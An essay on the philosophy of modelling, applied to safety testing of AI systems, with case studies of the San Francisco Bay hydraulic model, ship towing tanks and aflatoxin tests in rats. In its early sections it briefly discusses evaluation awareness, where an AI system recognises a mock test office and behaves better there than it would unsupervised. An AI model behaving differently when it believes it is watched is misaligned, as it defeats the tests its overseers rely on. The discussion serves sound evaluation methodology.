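# Inferring deployment behaviour from evaluation settings: similarity and distortion

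## What it takes to argue from a test to the world

Safety testers can seldom study an AI system in deployment, so they observe it in a setting they build and infer how it will behave once customers have it. Engineers reason the same way when they tow a small hull through a tank to learn about ships, as do biologists when they dose mice to learn about patients. Philosophers of science call this surrogative reasoning, which means reasoning about one thing to form hypotheses about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) traces the term to Swoyer. In this literature, a "model" is any such stand-in, such as a wooden car or a set of equations, whereas AI developers use the word for a trained network.

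Suppose a software company sells small firms an AI system that handles their correspondence. Its testers build a mock office with a mailbox full of invented messages, a calendar and a shared drive. The drive contains a file of staff salaries that the system has no reason to open for its job. The testers run the system through the same simulated working day 200 times. It answers the mail competently and never opens the file. A manager concludes from this that the system is safe in a real office.

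The manager may be right, but the conclusion is about something that nobody has observed. Its *target system*, which is what the claim is about, is the AI system at work in actual firms. The *test setting*, where the observation was made, is the mock office. Both have the same trained network, the same power to send and delete, and the same scaffold (the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions). Each of these is a *similarity*, a shared feature on which the conclusion relies. A *distortion* is a feature that someone deliberately makes different from the target. For example, a real assistant might come within reach of a confidential file on one working day in fifty, but the testers put one in every run to avoid waiting. Accidental differences do not count as distortions. If a single language model wrote all the invented messages, so that every client sounds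 alike, the mailbox differs from a real one in a way that nobody chose and perhaps nobody noticed.

Leaving something out is also different from distorting it. The mock office has no kitchen, but that omission does not imply anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* credits Jones and Godfrey-Smith with drawing the distinction in terms of truth. A mechanical model that gives only the planets' positions over time is a restricted description but a true one. Other philosophers, including Cartwright, allow an abstraction to omit causally relevant factors, which makes the distinction less clear. The mock office also has no supervisor. This omission is harmless if the AI system behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. If it behaves differently, the testers have portrayed an unsupervised office, even if they did not mean to.

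A *key* is the rule that turns a result in the test setting into a claim about the target. The term comes from the DEKI account of representation, which Nguyen and Frigg defend in *Scientific Representation*. The simplest example is the map of the London Underground, whose key pairs colours with lines. The manager's unspoken key is that the system will do in a real office whatever it does in the mock one. A *licence* is the evidence, together with the shared standards, that entitles people to draw the inference. *Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose* (Jacquart 2016), a thesis on models in astrophysics, treats whether an inference is licensed as a separate question from whether the model succeeded on its own terms. The mock office succeeded on its own terms, but it is still an open question what would license the inference to real firms.

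### Four kinds of claim

"Safe in a real office" is vague, and how the manager defines it determines how much the mock office must have in common with a real one.

If the system had opened the salary file in a single run, that would be enough for the testers to make an *existence claim*, namely that this system can open confidential files without a reason. The setting could be strange in other respects, because the claim covers only what can happen under some conditions. For customers to care, though, those conditions have to be ones that could arise at a firm.

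A *comparative claim* ranks systems or versions. An example is the claim that this year's version is more careful than last year's because it opened the file in 10 runs out of 200, compared with 30 for last year's. An absurdly tempting file probably raises both counts and may well leave their order unchanged. The comparison becomes unreliable when a distortion affects the two versions unequally. If this year's version is better at recognising that the office is fake (researchers call this evaluation awareness), it may leave the file alone for that reason, and in real firms it could be no more careful than last year's, or even less careful.

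To make a *rate claim*, a statement of how often the behaviour will occur in the target, the testers have to correct for how they altered the drive. If the system opens the confidential file in 10 of 200 runs, and a real assistant comes across such a file on one working day in fifty, they have to divide the 5 per cent rate by fifty, which gives 0.1 per cent of working days. This estimate is sound only if the system treats confidential files the same way when they are rare, and only if someone has measured how often a real assistant comes across them. A rate claim therefore needs the mix of situations in the test to match the mix in the target, or a correction for each known mismatch.

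The manager wants an *absence claim*: the system does not do this, or does it less often than some stated rate. This is the hardest kind of claim for a test to support. The mock office has to include a counterpart to every circumstance that might trigger the behaviour, even those nobody has thought of, and the test needs many runs. Suppose the true chance of the behaviour is one in a thousand each time a file is within reach. Then 200 runs will show no instance of it about 82 per cent of the time. Yet if 10,000 firms use the system and about 200 of them have such a file within reach on any given day, the system will open one about every five days. A single bad run is enough to establish the existence claim and refute an outright absence claim, but 200 clean runs give the absence claim only some support.

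Climate scientists are familiar with this difference in difficulty. Katzav argued that nobody can show that climate models are adequate for predicting long-term change within stated margins, and that modellers should instead ask whether their results are real possibilities, roughly meaning outcomes there is no good reason to rule out. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, accepts this advice and generalises it, suggesting that when it is unclear whether a model can serve one purpose, modellers look for a related purpose that is easier to achieve and still of interest. The testers could do the same, since their evidence may justify a comparative claim even if it does not justify an absence claim.

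### Why resemblance is not enough

The obvious remedy, making the mock office more like a real one, requires specifying the respects in which they should be alike. Realistic letterheads would increase the resemblance but probably wouldn't strengthen the inference. Giere (2004) acknowledges the problem in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*: "Anything is similar to anything else in countless respects." If similarity alone were enough to make one thing a model of another, everything would be a model of everything.

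Similarity also has different logical properties from representation, as Goodman pointed out. If A resembles B then B resembles A, and everything resembles itself, but representation usually has neither property. A photograph of the cracks in an aeroplane's wing represents the wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph. Some measures of similarity are asymmetric, which helps with direction, but they still count each thing as similar to itself. Putnam gives an example of resemblance without representation. An ant crawling across sand leaves a line that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to draw anyone, so the line is not a picture of him, however good the likeness.

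A badly designed mock office seems to misrepresent real offices, since people criticise bad tests because they are about something and get it wrong. This is another problem for the view that a test setting represents a real office only when it is similar to one in the relevant respects, because that view implies that the badly designed mock office isn't about real offices at all.

Declaring that a test represents a real setting does not justify conclusions about that setting either. Callender and Cohen hold that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone at the table decides that it does. Even if they are right, nobody will learn anything about Madagascar from the salt shaker. Similarly, a team that has only labelled a folder of invented messages "the office environment" has not yet shown that anyone can learn about real offices from it.

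These arguments concern what makes one thing a representation of another. Similarity may still matter a great deal for the separate question of whether a representation is accurate enough to trust.

### Respects, inferences, falsehoods and purposes

Giere's own solution is to include the people who use the model. He treats representation as a relation with four parts: "S uses X to represent W for purposes P." Scientists pick out certain features of the model and claim that these are similar, to some degree, to features of the real thing. Watson, for example, built his model of DNA out of tin and cardboard to show its physical structure, not its material. The angles in the model did not exactly match the bonding angles that later experiments found, but they were close enough to support the conclusion that DNA is a double helix. Which features must be similar, and how closely, depends on the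 purpose. Someone who studies diffusion can model water as a collection of molecules and someone who studies flow through pipes can model it as a continuous fluid without contradicting each other, because their purposes differ.

Giere's account gives the manager a sentence to complete. The testers use the mock office to represent a small firm's office in its tools, permissions and instructions, to a specified degree, in order to decide whether to give the system access to the shared drive. Once the sentence is written down, a critic can challenge it. Weisberg later turned the underlying idea into a weighted score of shared and unshared features. Toon (2012) objects that Giere still does not capture what scientists do when they use a model to represent the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the scientist's intention alone now makes the model a representation, leaving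 similarity as a standard of accuracy. This matters little to anyone judging a safety test, who mostly needs to know how accurate the test is in the stated respects.

Suárez's *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004) sets two necessary conditions for representation and does not look for a deeper relation that all representations share. A represents B only if A's "representational force" points to B, meaning that people's established use of A leads a competent and informed user to think of B. A must also allow such users to draw specific inferences about B. To see what the second condition adds, suppose a sheet of paper stands for the sea and two pens stand for ships. Moving the pens shows that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. If the pens instead stand for the sea and the paper for the ships, the stipulation is just as legitimate but supports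 far fewer inferences, because moving the pens and paper no longer shows that two ships might collide.

The conditions allow for error, since the inferences need not be true. They also depend on the person drawing the inferences being "competent and informed". A manager who sees "200 out of 200" without knowing that every run replayed the same simulated day cannot yet infer much. But Suárez deliberately doesn't explain how the inferences arise, so his account doesn't tell a reader which ones to trust. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, keep the focus on inference and supply five requirements. The conclusion must answer a relevant question about the target. The parts of the model must have a suitable interpretation in terms of the inquiry. The model's values must come from measurements of the target. The result must follow from the model, and nothing may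 defeat the inference. The manager's reasoning meets the relevance requirement tolerably well but fails the measurement requirement outright, because nobody measured anything in a real firm before building the mock one.

Elgin (2022) argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that distortion is often what makes a model useful. For example, to model a drop just before it breaks off from a dripping tap, physicists treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. Both assumptions are false, but they make the equations tractable and help explain why quite different liquids have the same shape at the moment of breaking. Elgin claims that a complete and true description of each drip, even if someone could produce it, would hide this common pattern among the details of every nozzle, viscosity and passing value of the surface tension. Biologists who model a population as infinite similarly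 remove the effects of chance, which are always present, to see what the other forces do.

Strevens holds that a model's falsehoods are permissible when they concern factors that make no difference to the result. Potochnik explains idealisation by the complexity of nature and the limits of human minds. Elgin thinks both accounts undervalue idealisation, and makes a stronger claim for it. She compares models to telescopes and the calculus, which extend what people can know and which nobody regards as crutches.

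This partly applies to AI testing. Testers who reduce the office to one instruction and one tempting file, and then vary the instruction, may learn what effect the instruction has, which a month of real correspondence would have hidden. But Elgin also says that a distortion that illuminates for one purpose can mislead for another. An economist can treat car buyers as perfectly rational because their quirks cancel out in the aggregate, but the same assumption would mislead a psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars. The stripped-down office can support a claim that a behaviour is possible, or a claim about what the instruction does, but it is a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs. A harder problem is knowing which features make no difference. Physicists have a theory for working out when the attraction between gas molecules is negligible, but nobody has a comparable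 theory of which details of a mailbox will change what a language model does.

Parker says an evaluator should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, and distinguishes two senses of adequacy. A model is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a computer model of storm surge, the rise of the sea near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to know whether the water at certain points on the coast will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. If the model is adequate for this type of use, forecasters who follow their usual method in the usual conditions will nearly always get the right answer.

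Adequacy in this sense depends jointly on the target, the user, the method, the background circumstances and the goal. A model that represents its target very well can still fail if its users cannot follow it, and one with large errors can succeed if the errors cancel. A good record in one type of use therefore does not guarantee success in another. Evaluators test adequacy directly when they can, by trying the model on a sample of the uses in question, but often they cannot. For example, scientists test a model of drifting radioactive material on other materials in other places, rather than wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor. Success there may count for little if those places have simple terrain and the land around the reactor is hilly. The mock office is an indirect test of this kind, and its worth depends on how much its conditions differ from those of deployment.

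Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a bad standard when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. This is common in AI testing, where the builder of a test may not know which manager will rely on it. Jacquart argues that evaluators need to assess similarity as well as adequacy, because extending a model to a new domain depends on how well it represents its target. This seems right. Suppose that results from the mock office had correctly predicted the system's conduct in a dozen accountancy firms. To extend the prediction to a medical practice, the company would need some idea of why it had worked, which means knowing which similarities were responsible.

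### Distortions to remove and distortions to keep

*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. The justification for an idealised test depends a good deal on whether anyone plans to remove the distortion.

McMullin called the temporary kind Galilean idealisation. A scientist simplifies to get started and puts the complications back later. Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom treated the electron by Newtonian mechanics, although electrons in low orbits move at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. Sommerfeld then added the relativistic corrections. His theory predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, small splittings in its lines that Bohr's model had missed, and it reduced to Bohr's model at low speeds. This showed that Bohr's results had not depended on the false assumption.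 Earman's strict version of the general rule is that an effect that disappears when the idealisations are removed was never genuine.

Scientists intend to keep some idealisations. Potochnik holds that they often make no effort to remove them because they are not aiming for greater accuracy, and Elgin's infinite populations are an example. Batterman and Rice point to others that nobody could remove without dismantling the model. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, also doubt that removal is simple. Scientists do not usually build a model by starting with the whole of reality and subtracting from it, so there is no series of subtractions to reverse.

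Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, defend a more modest version of McMullin's idea. They concede that nobody has a full representation of anything, so if justifying a model required returning to one, no model would be justified. But scientists can compare an idealised model with a somewhat less idealised one and learn where the first can be trusted. Sommerfeld's model of the atom was a real check on Bohr's, even though its proton still had no internal structure.

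The testers could take a similar approach. They could replace the invented messages with a firm's old mail, then add a supervisor who answers questions, then let the system write to staff who have agreed to take part, and count how often the system opens the file at each stage. Laymon's condition for trusting an ideal limit is that as the real situation comes closer to the idealised one, its behaviour should come closer too. If the count changes gradually from stage to stage, that gives some support for extrapolating to the real office. But physics also has singular limits, where the behaviour at the limit differs from the behaviour of everything on the way to it. Similarly, if a system can tell a real office from even a very good copy, the count might stay steady through every stage of the simulation and then jump in the real office.

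This kind of check is not available for the distortions that stay. The testers will keep putting a file in every run, because otherwise they would learn too slowly, and will keep using made-up salaries, because real ones would expose real people. To justify the inference in these cases, they need either a key that corrects for the distortion, as dividing by fifty does, or separate evidence that the feature makes no difference.

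### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists and social scientists sort the ways a study can fail into three categories, and people who evaluate AI have adopted the same terms.

*Construct validity* is whether a test measures what its makers claim it measures. The manager takes the 200 clean runs as a sign of restraint. If the system's search tool never listed the salary file, the runs reflect a fault in the tool instead. Some specialists in educational testing hold that validity depends on the argument for a particular use of a score, so they would say the same runs might be valid for one decision but not for another.

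*Internal validity* concerns whether a change made in a test caused the result seen there. Suppose testers add a written rule about confidential files, and the number of runs in which the system opens such a file falls from 24 to 6. If they also shortened the mailbox between the two sets of runs, they cannot tell which change caused the drop.

*External validity* is whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it, such as in other firms, with other staff, or after the next software update. It often conflicts with internal validity, because the control that isolates a cause also makes the setting unlike a real workplace. The testers might show beyond doubt that the confidentiality rule works when it stands alone at the top of the system's instructions, but that result may not hold if the firm that buys the system puts the rule on page 40 of a staff handbook.

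## Scale models in water: San Francisco Bay and the towing tank

In the 1940s a plan to dam San Francisco Bay won wide support in California. John Reber, who devised it, was an "actor, theatrical producer, and schoolteacher", according to *Ecology of San Francisco Bay, Pt 3* (2008). He wanted one barrier north of the city, from San Rafael to Richmond, and another to the south, wide enough to carry a railway and a road. Two freshwater lakes behind them, covering about 80,000 acres, would irrigate farms in the surrounding counties. A joint Army-Navy board rejected the plan in 1946 for economic, navigational and military reasons. Reber's supporters persisted, and in 1950 Congress authorised the US Army Corps of Engineers to study how to develop the bay.

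The Corps could not measure how the bay would behave with dams in it unless it built them, and a full-sized trial would have been ruinous to undo. It therefore built a concrete model of the bay, which now covers about 1.5 acres, in a warehouse in Sausalito. Engineers started construction in March 1956 and finished the model of the main part of the bay in 1957. They spent two years checking the model against the real bay, and more than three years studying Reber's barriers and seven other proposals. The Corps presented the results in July 1963. They were unfavourable to Reber's barriers, which nobody ever built.

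The claim about the target was therefore conditional: if someone built these barriers, the bay's tides, currents and saltiness would change in certain ways. Nobody has been able to compare that claim with the outcome, so the reasons for believing it depend on how the engineers built and checked the model.

### A bay ten times too deep

The model is built at 1:1000 horizontally and 1:100 vertically, which makes the water ten times too deep for its width. Electronic Design's *An Analog Hydraulic Model You Really Need to See* explains that the designers wanted a model of practical size with enough vertical detail. About two-thirds of the bay and its delta is less than 18 feet deep. At 1:1000 in every direction, 18 feet of water would be less than a quarter of an inch deep, and a four-foot tide would raise the surface by a twentieth of an inch. At a vertical scale of 1:100, the same water is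 about two inches deep and the tide about half an inch.

Water also flows differently in a thin film than in a deep channel. Engineers predict the difference with the Reynolds number, which is the speed of a flow times its depth (or, for a ship, the length of the hull), divided by the viscosity of the fluid. Flow is turbulent at high values, but at low values viscosity damps out the eddies and the water moves in smooth layers. A current of one metre per second in 18 feet of water has a Reynolds number of about 5 million. In an undistorted 1:1000 model the number would be about 160, far too low for turbulence. Distorting the shape of the bay raised it to about 5,000, which is high enough to keep the flow turbulent.

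The two scales also determine how fast the model has to run. A tide is a very long wave, and in water of depth h such a wave travels at √(gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The model's water is 100 times shallower than the bay's, so its waves travel √100 = 10 times more slowly. But they have only a thousandth of the distance to cover, so each journey takes a hundredth of the time (1000/10 = 100). An hour in the bay becomes 36 seconds in the model, and a day becomes 14.4 minutes. This agrees with the operators' figures. The Northern California Geological Society's *Army Corps of Engineers San Francisco Bay Model* reports that the pumps run the tides at 100 times their natural rate, and the Water Education Foundation's *Bay Model* (2014) gives 14 minutes for the ebb and flow.

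Currents have to slow down by the same factor of ten as the waves. Engineers express this requirement by saying that the Froude number, the speed of the flow divided by √(gh), should be the same in the model as in the bay.

Exaggerating the depth makes every slope ten times steeper, including the slope of the water's surface that drives the tide up the estuary, so the water would run too freely over smooth concrete. In the standard formula for steady flow in a wide channel, the slope equals a friction coefficient times V²/8gh, where V is the speed. Both V² and h are 100 times smaller in the model, so V²/h stays the same, and a slope ten times steeper needs a friction coefficient ten times larger. The designers supplied this friction by spreading copper strips throughout the model, though the real bay contains nothing like them.

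The formula gives only an overall figure, not the number of strips a particular channel needs. To work that out, the engineers used records from tide stations around the bay and adjusted the model's roughness until its tides matched, a process called *calibration*. A match obtained by tuning is weak evidence on its own, since someone with enough strips to move could probably reproduce almost any single set of records. It is stronger evidence if the model also matches records that were not used for tuning.

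A model with the right tides can still have the wrong salinity, because the strips that slow the water also stir it, which affects how fresh and salt water mix. Dutch researchers built a separate flume partly to learn how to better reproduce saltwater intrusion in a distorted model of Rotterdam's harbour. Brogdon (1979), in *Mayport-Mill Cove Model Study*, a Corps report on another model, lists hydraulics, salinity and shoaling (the build-up of sediment) as separate things to verify. For San Francisco Bay, the Corps relied on the model to reproduce tides, currents and mixing to scale, but relied on it only for trends in sediment. In the terms used earlier, the model supported comparative claims about sediment, such as that one channel would silt up more than another, but not rate claims.

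The dams raised a harder problem, because all the tide records came from a bay without any. A barrier would slow the currents behind it, and strips that gave the right friction at the old speeds might not do so at the new ones. The friction coefficient should hardly change while the flow stays turbulent, because the drag on an obstacle such as a strip then rises roughly with the square of the speed, as it does in the formula. But if the current in the earlier example fell to a tenth of its speed, the model's Reynolds number would fall from 5,000 to 500, which is about where turbulence dies out. The engineers therefore had more reason to trust the model where the water would keep moving than in the slack water behind a barrier.

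### Weisberg's measure of similarity

Weisberg made the Bay model a leading example in the philosophy of modelling while trying to state exactly what it means for a model to be similar to its target. *Getting Serious About Similarity* (Weisberg, 2012) starts from work by the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. This asymmetry rules out treating similarity as a simple distance. Tversky instead added up the features two things share and subtracted those only one has, with a weight on each group.

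Weisberg applies this to models and makes two changes. He separates attributes, which are a system's states and patterns, from mechanisms, which are the processes that produce them. The height of the tide at Sausalito is an attribute, and the pull of gravity on the water is part of a mechanism. He also turns the sum into a ratio, so that the score runs from 0 to 1:

S(m, t) = shared / (shared + extra + missing)

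where

shared = θf(Mₐ ∩ Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ ∩ Tₘ)

extra = αf(Mₐ − Tₐ) + βf(Mₘ − Tₘ)

missing = γf(Tₐ − Mₐ) + δf(Tₘ − Mₘ)

M stands for the model's features and T for the target's, with the subscript a for attributes and m for mechanisms. "Shared" features belong to both, "extra" features only to the model, and "missing" features only to the target. The function f adds up the weights of the features in a group, and the Greek letters set how much each group counts.

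Suppose an engineer lists ten features. The model and the bay share six: the height of the tide, its timing, the speed of the currents, the saltiness of the water, turbulence and flow under gravity. Only the model has copper strips and steepened slopes, and only the bay has wind and evaporation in the sun, since the model is indoors. With equal weights, the score is 6/10, or 0.6. If the engineer cares mainly about tides and gives their height and timing a weight of 5 each, the score rises to 14/18, or about 0.78, although neither the model nor the bay has changed. Weisberg accepts this because he thinks similarity depends partly on the modeller's purpose.

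Some purposes remove whole terms from the formula. Thomas Schelling put dimes and nickels on a chessboard to stand for two racial groups, and moved any coin that had fewer than 30 per cent of its own kind among its neighbours. The board became heavily segregated, although the rule never required most of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind. Schelling was showing one way a city could segregate, which is close to an existence claim, and for that purpose Weisberg ignores the mechanism terms and asks only whether the model reproduces the city's attributes.

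The measure is most useful when people disagree. Two engineers who know the same facts about the Bay model may still differ over whether it is good enough, and the formula lets them find out whether they have listed different features or weighted them differently. Weisberg says that background theory supplies the weights in the best case. He expects reasonable people to disagree where theory is underdeveloped, as he thinks it is in much of biology and social science.

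Parker (2015), in *Getting (even more) serious about similarity*, objects to the idea of a shared feature. The Bay model's Froude number is close to that of the real bay but not identical. To count it as shared, one has to say that both have "a Froude number within 0.1 of the real bay's", which Parker finds awkward. It is more natural to say that the two numbers are similar, but similarity is what the measure was supposed to explain. Weisberg (2015), in *Biology and Philosophy symposium on Simulation and Similarity*, replies that features can be ranges, and that even an ordinary measured value is a range because its precision is limited.

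That works for numbers, but Nguyen and Frigg doubt that it works for features without a natural scale, such as how rational an economic agent is. Khosrowi (2018), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, argues that Weisberg never says what it means to share a feature. If it means having identical features, many successful models count as surprisingly dissimilar to their targets. Khosrowi considers two looser definitions, finds problems with both, and recommends allowing different kinds of sharing depending on the context. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the generality that made the formula attractive.

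Parker also objects to Weisberg's assumption that a modeller can weight each feature separately, and the objection applies better to the Bay model than to Parker's own example. Parker imagines a model that predicts one quantity correctly because it overestimates a second and underestimates a third. Weisberg answers that the modeller should give weight to the quantity that matters, but concedes that tightly coupled features may need to be weighted together. The copper strips and the steepened slopes are coupled in this way. Each counts against the model as an extra feature, but the strips cancel an effect of the slopes, and removing them would make the model's tides inaccurate. An engineer could discover this by removing the strips and scoring the model again, but not from the list of features.

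The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection, that similarity accounts in general treat every idealisation as a misrepresentation and so have trouble explaining how an idealisation can help. In the Bay model, for example, the distorted depth makes the tides measurable.

### Why a model ship goes slower

To work out how powerful an engine a new ship needs, naval architects must know how much the water will resist its hull. They tow a small copy of the hull along a tank and measure the force. In the nineteenth century, the British engineer William Froude worked out how to predict the full-size ship's resistance from that force. Nguyen and Frigg set out the method in *Scientific Representation* (2022).

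Froude divided the resistance into two main parts. One is friction between the water and the hull, and the other comes from making waves as the ship pushes water aside. A hull and its scale model make the same pattern of waves when their Froude numbers are equal. For a ship the Froude number is V/√(gL), with the length L in place of the depth, so the model's speed has to be the ship's speed divided by the square root of the scale factor. A 1:25 model of a ship travelling at 20 knots has to travel at 20/√25 = 4 knots.

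Friction depends on the Reynolds number instead, and a model tested in water cannot match both this and the Froude number. The model is 25 times shorter and moves 5 times more slowly, so in the same water its Reynolds number is 125 times too small. To match the ship's, the model would have to travel at 25 × 20 = 500 knots, and its waves would then look nothing like the ship's. A liquid with 1/125 of the viscosity of water would allow both numbers to match, but no tank has such a liquid. Testers therefore match the Froude number and correct for the friction by calculation.

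For the correction they need a friction coefficient, C_F, which is the frictional force divided by ½ρSV², where ρ is the density of the water and S is the area of hull in contact with it. Froude obtained his friction figures by dragging planks through a tank at Torquay. He coated them with shellac varnish, paraffin wax or tin foil, or left the wood bare, and from the results derived a formula in which friction rises with the speed to the power 1.825. Modern tanks generally use a line that the International Towing Tank Conference (ITTC), an association of ship-testing organisations, adopted in 1957:

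C_F = 0.075 / (log₁₀ Re − 2)²

Re is the Reynolds number. At Re = 10⁷ the logarithm is 7, so C_F = 0.075/5² = 0.0030. For a ship with a Reynolds number 125 times higher, the logarithm is about 9.1, and C_F falls to about 0.0015.

Suppose the ship is 140 metres long, with 3,500 square metres of hull under water, and the towing carriage measures a force of 50 newtons on the model. The calculation below uses rounded figures and assumes the same water for the ship and the model.

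| | Model | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.6 m | 140 m |
| Speed | 4 knots | 20 knots |
| Froude number | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Reynolds number | 10 million | 1.3 billion |
| Friction coefficient | 0.0030 | 0.0015 |
| Friction | 36 N | 280,000 N |
| Wave-making resistance | 14 N | 220,000 N |
| Total resistance | 50 N | 500,000 N |

The testers calculate the model's friction from the formula and subtract it from the 50 newtons, which leaves 14 newtons for the waves. At corresponding speeds, wave-making resistance grows in proportion to the weight of water the hull displaces, so they multiply the 14 newtons by 25³ = 15,625. They calculate the ship's friction separately, with the lower coefficient, and add it to the wave-making resistance. If they had multiplied the whole 50 newtons by 15,625, they would have predicted about 780,000 newtons and ordered an engine over 50% more powerful than the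 ship needs.

### The DEKI account

Nguyen and Frigg use this calculation to argue that similarity alone does not explain how people learn from models. The shipbuilder deliberately runs the model at a different speed from the ship, then converts the measurements using factors that vary by quantity. A defender of similarity can reply that the speeds differ only so that the waves will match. Nguyen and Frigg agree that the shared shape and wave pattern play some role, but they object that calling the method "similarity" after someone has worked it out does not describe how the shipbuilder reasons.

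Their own account takes its name from four elements. *Denotation* makes the model stand for a particular target, as the block of wood stands for the ship and its tip for the bow. *Exemplification* picks out the features that matter. In a paint shop, a swatch exemplifies royal blue because it is royal blue and refers to that colour, but it doesn't exemplify its weight or rectangular shape, which are irrelevant there. A model hull exemplifies resistance in a towing tank, where someone can measure it, but not in a travel agent's window. *Keying-up* converts the exemplified features into features that the target might have. This step turns the 14 newtons into 220,000. Finally, *imputation* ascribes the result to the target. The shipbuilder asserts, perhaps falsely, that the ship will meet this resistance.

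In this account, a model is an object together with an interpretation of it. A barrel can therefore be a model of a ship if someone interprets it as one, for instance by deciding which end is the bow. The economists Phillips and Newlyn built a machine of pipes and tanks in which the flow of water represented the flow of money, and it too needed an interpretation to be a model. The account also covers the badly designed mock office, which was a problem for the similarity view. The mock office can denote real offices and its designers can ascribe features to them, so it is about real offices even if every feature they ascribe is wrong.

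Nguyen and Frigg argue that a key can rest on a similarity but does not have to. For example, litmus paper turns red in acid, and people read the acidity from the colour, though redness is not at all like acidity. This is their reply to the objection that the key is only a new name for the similarities that Giere's modellers propose.

A more serious limitation is that the account does not supply the key. Nguyen and Frigg call it "a blank to be filled" and leave it to the model's users to fill. They also say that the truth of an ascription, and the reasons to believe it, have to be settled elsewhere. That is reasonable for a theory of representation, but it means a model can satisfy all four conditions with a useless key. Two tank operators who apply different friction formulas to the same measurement of 50 newtons can recommend different engines, and DEKI describes both procedures equally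 well.

### How engineers filled in the key

By 1957 American tanks had adopted a friction line based on the work of Karl Schoenherr, while many European tanks still used Froude's coefficients, so a shipowner's forecast depended partly on where the test took place. The 1957 line gave them a common rule, which is a convention as well as a summary of physical evidence. The conference described it as an interim solution for practical engineering purposes, and made it steeper than Schoenherr's line at low Reynolds numbers, partly so that models of different sizes would give more consistent predictions for the same ship.

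Froude could use theory to separate wave resistance from friction and to match the speeds of model and ship, but theory could not show that the resulting predictions were right for ships. Ships had Reynolds numbers far beyond any in his plank experiments, where the longest planks were about 50 feet. In 1871 he had another ship tow a naval vessel, HMS *Greyhound*, and measured the pull on the towrope. The results agreed well with those he scaled up from a model, once he allowed for the roughness of the *Greyhound*'s hull.

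Shipbuilders still make such comparisons. Before handing over a new ship, they run it over a measured course and record its speed and engine power. Testers at the towing tank compare these trials with their forecasts and work out a correction, called a correlation allowance, which they add to later forecasts for similar ships. The ITTC's 1978 procedure sets out the whole calculation, including allowances for hull shape, hull roughness and air resistance. Testers also fix studs or a strip of sand near the model's bow to make the flow turbulent, because the friction line applies to turbulent flow and the flow around a small, smooth model may not be turbulent enough. Like the copper strips in the Bay model, the studs correspond to nothing on the ship and are there to make the flow more like that at full size.

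The towing tank thus has a record of checked predictions that the Bay model lacked for Reber's dams. Tanks have tested thousands of hulls that were later built and measured, whereas the Corps had one bay and nobody built the dams. But a tank's record covers only the kinds of ship in it. A correlation allowance from slow tankers is a poor guide to a fast boat that skims over the surface, because the area of hull in the water changes with speed. Hulls that release air bubbles to reduce friction are also hard to predict from a model, because the bubbles do not shrink in proportion to it.

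The method can also fail on an ordinary ship when engineers use it to answer a new question. When a propeller turns fast enough, the pressure on its blades drops so low that the water boils into bubbles of vapour. This is called cavitation, and it can damage the metal. To reproduce it at 1:25, the pressure around the model propeller would have to be 25 times lower too. In an open tank, atmospheric pressure isn't scaled down. For a ship's propeller five metres down, the pressure at the model is about 17 times too high, which suppresses the bubbles. Even a thousand bubble-free runs in such a tank would not support the absence claim that the ship's propeller will not cavitate. Engineers therefore test for cavitation in closed tunnels or special tanks from which they can pump some of the air.

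## Laboratory rats and AI models trained to misbehave

Naval architects can calculate the drag on a ship from the drag on a small hull because the same equations govern both. Toxicologists have no such equations for predicting a person's response to a poison from a rat's, and the case of aflatoxin shows how they manage without them. In 1960, peanut meal contaminated with aflatoxin B1 began to kill turkeys and other poultry across Europe. The poison comes from a mould that also grows on maize. *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) reviews the animal experiments that followed. Rats developed liver cancer, and their risk rose with the dose. Rainbow trout were even more sensitive, and 70 per cent of those given feed with 8 parts per billion had liver tumours 12 months later. A standard strain of laboratory mice developed no liver tumours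 on feed with up to 150,000 parts per billion.

Nobody could ethically feed aflatoxin to volunteers to find out whether people respond to it more like rats or mice. Surveys showed that people exposed to the toxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of the disease.

### The extrapolator's circle

The crudest policy is to assume that a result in one species holds in another unless there is a known reason to doubt it. Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a philosophical study of extrapolation. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, that this policy oddly makes an inference from one species to another easier to justify the less anyone knows about them. It also gives conflicting predictions about whether aflatoxin causes cancer in people, depending on whether one starts from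 rats, which suggest it does, or mice, which suggest it doesn't.

A more careful toxicologist would want to know that the toxin works the same way in rats and people. This leads to what Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains it with a causal chain. Suppose that in rats X causes Z, and Z causes Y. To confirm the same chain in people, researchers would have to show that X causes Z in people and that Z causes Y in people. They would then already know that X causes Y in people, so they wouldn't need the rat study.

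### Comparing only the stages that may differ

Steel's way out is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal. They then compare it with the human mechanism only at stages where the species are likely to differ, and preferably at a late stage through which every effect on the outcome has to pass. Khosrowi illustrates this with a longer chain, from exposure (C) to cancer (Y):

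C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Suppose the species are likely to differ at Z and E, and the toxin can cause cancer only through E. If exposure changes E in people as it does in rats, researchers do not need to examine the earlier stages in people, because any differences there do not stop the effect from reaching E.

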